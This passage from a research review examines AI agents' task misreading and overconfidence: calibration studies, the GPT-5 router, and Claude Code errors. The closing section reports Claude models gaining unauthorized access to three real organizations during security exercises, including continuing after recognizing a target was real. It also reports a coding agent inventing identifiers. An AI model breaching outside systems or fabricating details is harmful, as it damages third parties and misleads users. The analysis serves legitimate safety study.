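Discarding bad starts can also save computation. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them with a second model, and continued only the best 16. A majority vote over these 16 was about as accurate as one over all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. Some of this saving may have been possible without picking good starts, because a majority vote often gains little accuracy from its last few dozen runs.

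Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, instead trained models to stop sooner. They defined commitment as the first point at which a model forced to answer gives the *correct* answer, and withheld the reward from runs that appeared to continue well past it. Reasoning became 19% shorter on school mathematics, 18% shorter on tool use and 4% shorter on programming, but 5% longer on general knowledge questions. Accuracy held steady or rose in three of the four areas. In programming, the best score during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the final model solved 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without the change.

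When a model is deployed, nobody knows whether its answer is right when it commits to that answer. Stopping the reasoning there saves as many tokens on a misread task as on a routine one, but it also removes any chance the model had of recovering from the misreading.

### A wrong step and a wrong reading

Most of these experiments study wrong steps rather than misread tasks. If a model adds 3 and 4 and gets 6, its method may still be right, and checking the sum will reveal the error. Checking each step of the column-renaming agent's work would not have revealed that it had misread the task, because every step was correct for text replacement.

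For this reason, misreadings could be harder to correct than the errors in these experiments, but the evidence is thin. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that a model can recover more easily from an error that contradicts other text than from one that leaves everything consistent. On Bridges, a board that contradicted the list of moves lowered performance by 7.8 points, while a broken rule with no visible contradiction lowered it by 10.6. On Undead, the drops were about equal, at 11.7 and 11.3 points respectively.

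The car-wash experiments come closest to tracing a misread task. Jo found that in about 70% of Sonnet's wrong answers in February, the model treated the question as one about distance and never considered what had to be at the car wash. But in about 10%, it acknowledged that the car had to be there and still recommended walking, so even here some of the wrong answers had another cause.

A more direct test would change only how the model describes the task. Researchers could start its reasoning in some runs with a sentence that calls the car-wash question a choice about a short trip, and in others with an arithmetic error about how long the walk takes. If the model corrected the arithmetic error much more often than the misdescription, that would be evidence that misreadings are harder to undo than other early errors.

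## Measurements of confidence before, during and after a task

Early research on whether language models can predict their own success was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often they were right. The paper used two other measures for open questions. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has proposed is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives, before proposing an answer, that it knows the answer. The researchers had to train models to produce P(IK) from a record of their right and wrong answers.

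Two of the results were less encouraging for misread tasks. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and worse calibrated. When a model had learned to estimate P(IK) only on trivia, its estimates still helped to rank questions about arithmetic, code and stories, but they were poorly calibrated.

### Coding tasks and a game with money at stake

Barkan and colleagues tested models on 1,140 Python tasks. All of the models were overconfident, even though the prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at ranking the tasks by their chance of success. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, although several of them ranked the tasks better than most of the Claude models.

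The researchers then ran a game in which overconfidence cost money. A model received nine offers in a row, each for a Python task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could still see its earlier offers, solutions and results.

Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with an equal chance of each. They adjusted the set for two models released later. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average, while one that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Telling them apart should have been easier than in ordinary work because the set left out borderline tasks.

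All the models kept predicting success rates above 50%, even though they could not do half the tasks, but some became more selective. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 accepted about as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet earned more because it turned down the offers it was least confident about, not because it had become better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. The prompt had also told the models that failing an accepted task meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful, so the game partly tested whether they followed this advice.

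Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally, using estimates that were too high. They found that each model had a fairly consistent threshold above which it accepted, and that all the models were somewhat averse to risk. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected gain from accepting is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1 dollars. A model that puts its chances at 80% expects to gain 60 cents, but if its true chances are 50%, it gains nothing on average.

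The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. One of the tests was whether a model's choices fit a utility function *u* that rises with its winnings *w*. The researchers calculated *u* from the threshold *p*<sub>T</sub>, at which the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

This can be rearranged as

$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\bigl[u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr]$$

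Any threshold strictly between 0 and 100% therefore gives a rising function, so a model with such thresholds couldn't fail this test. The consistency of the thresholds is better evidence, but the models wrote each estimate and decision in the same short reply, so the two were likely to agree.

Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while the probabilities it assigns to the words of the answer better track whether the answer is right. If so, stated confidence should predict what a model decides better than whether it succeeds, which is roughly what happened in the game.

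### Estimates by the agent doing the work

Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified for their third experiment. It is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in a real software project. After every tool call, up to a limit of 70, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the agent learned more about the task.

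Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve, so at first their estimates became better at distinguishing successes from failures. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and in the later steps their estimates distinguished the two less well than at the start. Several of the Sonnet models improved again when asked to reflect on their submitted work.

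Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after their first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although this experiment let them reason before giving an estimate.

### Estimates by a separate reviewer

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had one agent attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and a second agent, running on the same model, estimate the chance of success on each. The second agent could read the project's files but couldn't change them or run code. Solutions in SWE-bench Pro change an average of 107 lines across about four files.

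The table shows the average estimate at each stage:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After the work, the reviewer saw the finished patch (the changes to the code) and gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. Before the work, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

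Estimates made before the work seemed to discriminate slightly better than those made after it, even though they were made with less information. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. The uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals for Claude of 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues point out that the difference has the same direction for all three models, but this would happen fairly often by chance. Gemini's result adds little evidence, because Gemini gave nearly every task an estimate close to 100% before the work.

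The paper's explanation is that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task difficult. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. The first reviewer gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting it needed in Chromium, the software qutebrowser uses to display pages. The second reviewer saw the patch, wrote that its logic "seems sound" and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

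The second reviewer had more information but used it to check whether the patch made sense as written. Like the column-renaming agent's search for the old name, this check could not test the assumption the work depended on. The qutebrowser case illustrates the explanation but does not show how often it applies.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The two studies seem to disagree about whether confidence rises or falls during a task. Barkan and colleagues saw it rise for all the Sonnet models. Kaddour and colleagues saw it fall in 71% of runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% of runs with Claude Opus 4.5, a pattern they call "cold feet".

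The studies asked different agents and gave them different information:

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the estimate | The agent doing the work | A separate agent on the same model |
| When | After every tool call | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run |
| What it was judging | Its own work so far | A record of another agent's work so far |
| What the prompt emphasized | Accurate estimates, and a budget of tool calls larger than necessary | Whether the approach was sound, and any signs of confusion |

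A reviewer may mark down work because it is unfinished, while the agent doing the work may expect to complete the remaining steps. Claude's estimates as a reviewer fit this explanation, averaging 17% when three-quarters of the work was done and 61% when it saw the finished patch. But the prompt also changed between these stages, and asking a reviewer to look for confusion could itself lower its confidence.

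The studies also used different tasks and different Claude models, so the difference in their results may not be due to who reviewed the work. A better comparison would pause the same runs at the same points and ask both the working agent and a separate reviewer for an estimate.

Neither change in confidence reliably predicted the outcome. In the second study, each model's average confidence on successful runs stayed within about 5 points of its average on failed runs. Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 a quarter of the way through to 0.52 at the later checks. Gemini's AUROC, by contrast, rose from 0.49 to 0.64. An agent that stopped when its confidence fell and continued when it rose would therefore often abandon good work or persist with bad work.

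### How a model's own answer affects its confidence

An agent that estimates its own chances of success can see its earlier decisions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how seeing an earlier answer affects confidence on a much simpler task. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked again, either leaving the first answer in view or replacing it with "xx". They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its first answer, after rescaling its probabilities to match its accuracy.

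When the first answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. When the first answer was visible, its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high and it never changed its mind. The model received no new information about the city in either case.

Another experiment showed that the model wasn't just copying. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the visible answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its correct answer in place.

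The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Another model's answer should be at least as good evidence as Gemma's own, but Gemma gave it no extra weight. This counts against a simple version of the idea that a model sticks with its first reading because it treats the text as evidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in six open-weight models, which gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

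The evidence that models rate their own work higher is weaker for long coding tasks. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches and their own on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's patches 51%, which the researchers describe as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches may have been better, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks.

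Criticism can have the opposite effect and move a model too far. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and another model known to be right 70% of the time chooses A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}\approx 0.63$$

so B is still the better answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice by an average factor of about 2.6. A drop 2.6 times as large would take the 80% down to about 36%, and the model would switch to A. It gave agreeing advice roughly the right weight.

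The researchers found the same tendency to keep a visible first answer in the larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview. All of these models are old, and choosing the more likely latitude for a city is very different from deciding what kind of task one has. If the results carry over, a model working alone will stick to a misreading too firmly, but it may give up a correct reading when a person questions it. A model that changes its answer when challenged, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Jo asked about the car wash, hasn't necessarily discovered its mistake.

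### Asking for bugs and rescaling estimates

Kaddour and colleagues tried asking the reviewer to find problems in the finished patch before estimating whether it was correct. This reduced overconfidence in all three models:

| | Overconfidence, ordinary review | Overconfidence, search for bugs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 points | 26 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
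| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 40 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 20 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

One task was to fix a missing identifier in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added one line to put the identifier on the list of fields to retrieve. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. The review that looks for bugs costs 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary review.

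Searching for bugs can reduce a reviewer's overconfidence by lowering its confidence in all patches or by lowering it more for bad ones. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on those that failed, so the search made it more pessimistic without helping it distinguish bad patches from good ones. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. These larger drops on failed patches are promising but could be due to chance.

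Where the only benefit is general pessimism, rescaling the estimates is cheaper. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to a record of past estimates and results:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,p_{\text{old}}+b)}}$$

Rescaling cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. But giving every patch a 35% chance of working would make the error about as low, because 35% of them worked. Rescaling with a positive *a* keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Rescaling also depends on future tasks resembling past ones. If exceptions become more common, the rescaled estimates will be too high again.

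Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work also reduced the calibration error somewhat, from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. With success rates this low, almost anything that reduces the estimates will improve calibration, so the improvement doesn't show that the lower estimate was better at telling failures from successes. For both models, the higher estimate was better at this.

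Another remedy is to present a model's answer as if a user had written it, which counters the model's bias towards its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that this improved calibration by up to 26% without further training.

### Training on outcomes

Developers can also train an agent to state better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Part of its reward was 1 minus the Brier score for this confidence *c*, given the eventual outcome *Y* (1 or 0):

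$$r=1-(c-Y)^2$$

If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

which is highest when *c* = *p*. With a 20% chance of success, for example, an agent earns 0.84 on average for saying 20% and only 0.35 for saying 90%.

Hathidara tested four versions of this reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without a significant change in how often the agent succeeded. However, most of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of steps were part of successful attempts. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have had almost no calibration error.

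The agent's confidence predicted success better over the first three steps, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%.

Hathidara warns that such a score, which pools steps from many tasks, can hide poor prediction within each task. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard task. It gives 80% confidence to every attempt at the easy task and 20% to every attempt at the hard one. Pairing each success with each failure makes 36 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 25, the two are tied in 10, and the failure has the higher confidence in one. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (25 + 5)/36, or 0.83. But within either task it is 0.5, because the agent gives its successes and failures the same confidence.

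When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, the trained agents' AUROC over the first three steps was between 0.59 and 0.66, up or down slightly from 0.61 before training, and no version improved significantly. The AUROC at the first step was close to chance. The agents had learned which tasks they tended to fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. This comparison is imprecise because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

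Pooling steps from different points in an attempt is also misleading. A rule that used no information from the agent and lowered the confidence score with every step had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than the untrained agent's 0.74. The rule worked because late steps mostly came from long, failing attempts.

In a second simulation, TextWorld, the trained agent did become better at telling apart attempts at the same task in the first few steps. But a version trained without the confidence reward did about as well over those steps, so the reward may not have caused the gain.

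Comparing attempts at the same task is particularly important for studying misreading, because a useful confidence signal should be lower in attempts where the agent misreads the task than in attempts where it reads it correctly. The AUROC scores from Barkan and Kaddour's studies don't measure this, because they compare confidence across different tasks. A model could score above 0.5 in those studies just by recognizing that some tasks are generally harder.

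### Whether misreading causes the overconfidence

These studies show that models overestimate their chances of success. None of them recorded what kind of task the model thought it was doing, so they don't show that misreading the task causes the overestimate.

A model can be overconfident without misreading the task. If it estimates a 75% chance of success on every task, it will be 40 points overconfident on a test where it succeeds 35% of the time and 20 points underconfident on one where it succeeds 95% of the time. Moore and his colleagues found this pattern, including substantial underconfidence on easy tests. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that the confidence of three models varied less with difficulty than people's does. The agents solved only 22% to 35% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so confidence that varies too little with difficulty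 could by itself produce much of their overconfidence.

A model may also understand a task without knowing that it performs badly. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a researcher describes a chatbot that played Pictionary, a game of guessing what a drawing shows, without realizing how poorly it was doing. There is no sign in this description that the chatbot mistook the game for something else.

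If misreading is the main cause of overconfidence, the overconfidence should be concentrated on exceptions that look routine. The agent that renamed the column, for example, is well calibrated when no outside program uses the column, and 98 points overconfident when one does. If models instead don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty, they should also be overconfident on hard tasks that they read correctly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask a model to describe what a task requires before it estimates its confidence, have experts judge the description, and compare overconfidence on correctly and incorrectly described tasks of similar difficulty.

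The two failures that Kaddour and colleagues describe in detail seem to have different causes. In the qutebrowser case, the first reviewer understood the task and identified a fact that the agent might not know, so the failure looks like missing knowledge. The OpenLibrary case looks more like a misread task. The patch would have been right if the task had only been to add a field to a list, and the ordinary reviewer judged it as if that were the whole task.

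## Cases from AI systems in use and under test

Most experiments so far have used problems that researchers wrote or altered to mislead a model. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, systems misjudged, or seemed to misjudge, tasks that nobody had designed to mislead them. The first case involves a router in ChatGPT that decided how hard each question was. In the second, a coding agent made up details on turns where it hadn't reasoned. In the third, several models broke into real organizations' systems during what they had been told was an exercise.

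These cases involve real users and real harm, under conditions that nobody planned. But they have no comparison groups, and because the companies hold most of the records, outsiders depend largely on what the companies choose to report.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that quickly chooses between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It therefore has to judge a question's difficulty before any reasoning takes place, which Tan and colleagues found hard to do well.

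Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* describes users' early complaints, including posts that showed GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

An outage isn't task misclassification. When the router is down, a hard question can reach the fast model without anything having judged it easy.

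Altman also said that OpenAI was changing the router's "decision boundary", which determines whether a question goes to the fast model or the reasoning model, so that users would get the right model more often. The change suggests that OpenAI thought the router was making poor choices even when it was working. But Altman didn't say how often it had chosen wrongly, or whether it had mostly sent hard questions to the fast model or easy ones to the reasoning model.

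Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many people blamed the router for GPT-5's poor performance. They had little way of knowing why an answer was bad. At launch it wasn't clear which model had written a given answer, and OpenAI promised to change this. The fast model may have been weak, since Axios judged it much less of an advance than the reasoning model. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes split one question between models that then contradicted each other, though he couldn't confirm it.

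Someone with OpenAI's logs could settle the matter by sampling questions that the router, while working, sent to the fast model, giving each one to both models, and counting how many only the reasoning model got right. These accounts include no such count, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details that OpenAI did not disclose.

OpenAI's training method for the router gives some reason to expect misclassification. The router learned from how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and the measured correctness of responses. The first two signals register an error only if users notice it. If a user asks about the altered cowboy riddle and is satisfied with the answer about the horse, those signals will indicate that the fast model was good enough. Measured correctness could catch the error, but only on questions for which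 OpenAI knew the right answer.

### How ChatGPT's routing has changed

OpenAI has since handed most of these decisions to users, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Automatic switching becomes the default for everyone who is logged in, and paying users can also select the reasoning model themselves |
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking |
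| 12 November 2025 | The fast model, now GPT-5.1 Instant, starts to reason a little on tougher questions |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI removes automatic switching from the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan |
| 17 March 2026 | Auto moves into a configuration menu on the other plans |
| 10 June 2026 | Plus and Pro users get a simpler menu, with a setting for whether Instant may switch to more reasoning |
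| 14 September 2026 | OpenAI retires automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users, except for safety purposes |

Plus and Pro users now have a slider for how much thought goes into an answer, and OpenAI recommends moving it up for work such as planning, research and coding. OpenAI says that on these plans, asking the Instant mode to "think harder" no longer makes it switch, although the original router treated such requests as a cue. Automatic reasoning is still used elsewhere, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that it may use up a customer's reasoning allowance even while Instant is selected.

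This retreat doesn't prove that the router misjudged questions. OpenAI said that it removed switching from the cheaper plans "to maximize choice". The Decoder, citing reporting by WIRED, suggested that most users didn't want to wait for a reasoning model. If so, users could have disliked the router because it correctly sent hard questions to a model that took minutes to answer. The Decoder also wrote that many users found the routing opaque and that it didn't always pick the most capable model, but a router that always picked that model would be unnecessary.

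Letting users choose with a slider helps when they know something about a question that its wording doesn't reveal. But a user who, like the system, mistakes an exception for a routine request has no reason to move the slider.

Users can also get less reasoning than they asked for even when the system has made no judgment about their question. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of two settings for GPT-5.2 and accidentally lowered a third, Extended, which people chose to get more reasoning. It restored Extended on 4 February. To users, a worse answer caused by this mistake would have looked the same as one caused by the system misjudging their question.

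### Claude Code and the turns without reasoning

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model itself decides on each turn whether to reason and for how long, without a separate router. This feature is called adaptive thinking. According to *Steering thinking*, in Anthropic's current documentation, the model assesses how complex a request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer. It may answer a simple factual question without reasoning.

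The user or developer can set an effort level, from low to max, which makes the model more or less inclined to reason. Even at the highest levels, the model may skip reasoning on requests that only process a tool's result, and it tends to reason less as a conversation gets longer. Skipping reasoning saves time when the result is what the model expected, but the first sign that an agent has misread its task is likely to appear in a tool's result.

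In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. One of them sent Anthropic the transcripts of five sessions. In early April Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied on Hacker News. He had read all five and found that every request had been sent with effort set to high, so a low effort setting couldn't have caused the errors.

Cherny found instead that the model had made up details on some turns: a version number for the software interface of Stripe, a payments company; the ending of a git SHA, the string that identifies a saved version of some code; and a list of software packages. It had written no reasoning on those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and said his team was investigating.

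Each of these details has a familiar format, so a model can easily write one that looks right, but getting it right means looking it up. If a model misclassified the task as simple recall, it would treat it as needing no reasoning. The pattern fits this explanation well, but five transcripts can't establish that misclassification happened.

Cherny didn't say how many turns without reasoning were correct, which is the main gap. Suppose 60% of all turns had no reasoning and only the three errors he listed occurred. If errors had nothing to do with reasoning, all three would still fall on turns without it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The user had also picked these sessions because something had gone wrong in them. A proper test would rerun the same turns many times, with reasoning forced on in half of the runs and off in the rest.

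As a workaround, Cherny suggested a setting that gives the model a fixed reasoning budget. Two people replied that they had tried it, and one reported a huge improvement. The other, apparently the user who had sent the transcripts, still got poor answers. This user said that in one new session the model made up an answer without researching anything. If the setting was working, a fixed reasoning budget wasn't enough in that session to make the model recognize that it needed to look something up.

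### What Anthropic's postmortem explains

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic traces the wider complaints to three product changes, all of which it had undone or fixed by 20 April. The update doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

Comparing the dates with Cherny's comment shows which of these changes could account for the five transcripts:

| Change | In effect | Could it explain the five transcripts? |
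|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | No, because every request asked for high effort |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Possibly |
| Anthropic told the model to keep its text short | 16 to 20 April | No, because Cherny wrote his comment before this change |

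The bug made the model continue working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. This explains forgetfulness and repetition better than it explains Cherny's finding, since he described turns on which the model never wrote any reasoning. A history with most of its reasoning removed might have made the model less likely to reason on the next turn, because language models tend to continue the pattern of a text. That is speculation, and Anthropic doesn't suggest it.

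The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic explains why many people had worse results over several weeks and Cherny explains errors in one person's sessions. The postmortem does not report what, if anything, the investigation of adaptive thinking found.

The first change may have worked partly through adaptive thinking. Anthropic now says that the model may skip reasoning on simple queries at medium effort, while at high effort it reasons on most requests that would benefit. Lowering the default would then have made more turns depend on the model's judgment of what is simple.

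In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort did only slightly worse than high effort. The instruction to write less went through several weeks of testing without a problem. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after users complained and it ran a broader set of tests. Averages can easily hide this kind of harm. If less reasoning made no difference on 95% of tasks but cut the success rate on the other 5% from 80% to 40%, the overall rate would fall by only two percentage points. A user who worked mostly on those tasks would succeed about half as often.

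### Security exercises that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models judged their situation as signs accumulated that it was real.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find information hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment.

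Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about 0.004%, were part of the three incidents. This rate is a poor measure of how often models misjudge such a situation, because the total includes every run in which the model never came across a real system. Anthropic doesn't report how often models went ahead when they did come across one, which would be a more useful figure.

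The models' first reading was wrong but hardly careless. They had explicit instructions that nothing was real, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target isn't clear evidence against a simulation. In this respect the case differs from the renaming of the database column, where nobody had misinformed the agent. It is relevant here because of what the models did next:

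| Model | Runs | How it judged the situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognized in every run that the system was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Saw that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Took real machines for simulated ones until late in the run, then concluded that its target was real | Stopped |

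Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a model keeping its view of a situation despite evidence against it. Early in the run, it wrote that if this was the real internet, the step it was considering would be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then returned to the view that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognize the organizations that certified its secure connections, although they were genuine. It also took the 2026 date on the computers as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered, and when outside computers later reacted to what it had done, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

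Both of its reasons were weak. People use a model for months or years after its training ends, so it should expect unfamiliar dates and names in real use too. Seeing them should have left it about as unsure as before. Its treatment of the later reactions resembles the chess players' fixation on the familiar win.

Even a strong belief that the target was simulated wouldn't have justified continuing. Suppose Mythos 5 had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and that harming a real organization is 1,000 times as bad as abandoning an exercise. The expected harm of continuing would then be 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 times the harm of stopping. Anthropic similarly writes that going to such lengths fell short of ideal behavior, whatever the model believed.

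Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. It recognized that the system was real and carried on. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so it still misunderstood the task. Anthropic's explanation of the other two runs is less clear. It says in general that models continued after recognizing a real system because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two runs. In the others, the model may have understood that it was attacking an outsider and continued anyway, which would be a more serious problem than misunderstanding the task.

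The research model corrected its misreading when it noticed that a machine it had reached belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded on its own that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

The prompt also contributed, because it set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden information. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. Huang and colleagues saw the same weakness in ordinary computer tasks, where agents rarely asked about missing constraints.

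### Whether newer models judge better

Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but cautions that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. Two of the models had only one run each. Even if the research model stopped in only half of such situations, it would have a 50% chance of stopping in a single run. The three models also had different scenarios and saw different evidence, and an unrelated cloud account may be a clearer sign than anything Mythos 5 encountered.

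The account comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which has an interest in how its newest model looks. The affected organizations hadn't detected the activity, so they couldn't give their own account of it. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest to protect those organizations. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The review would include access to all the transcripts.

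Even full transcripts would leave some doubt about why the models acted as they did. Scalena and colleagues found that much of a model's written reasoning comes after it has settled on an answer. Mythos 5's reasoning may have led it to dismiss a real concern, as its text suggests, or it may have written that reasoning to justify a decision it had already made to continue.

Researchers could compare the models fairly by giving each one the same scenario many times, with the same signs that a target is real appearing at the same points, and counting how often it stops. But a safe test would need a sealed environment, where a model that decides it is in a simulation is right. A model that continued might have missed the signs, or it might have recognized that they were fake. Researchers could address this by telling the models in advance to stop whenever they aren't sure that a target is simulated.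 The test would then measure whether the models act on their doubts, but not whether they would have done so without the instruction.
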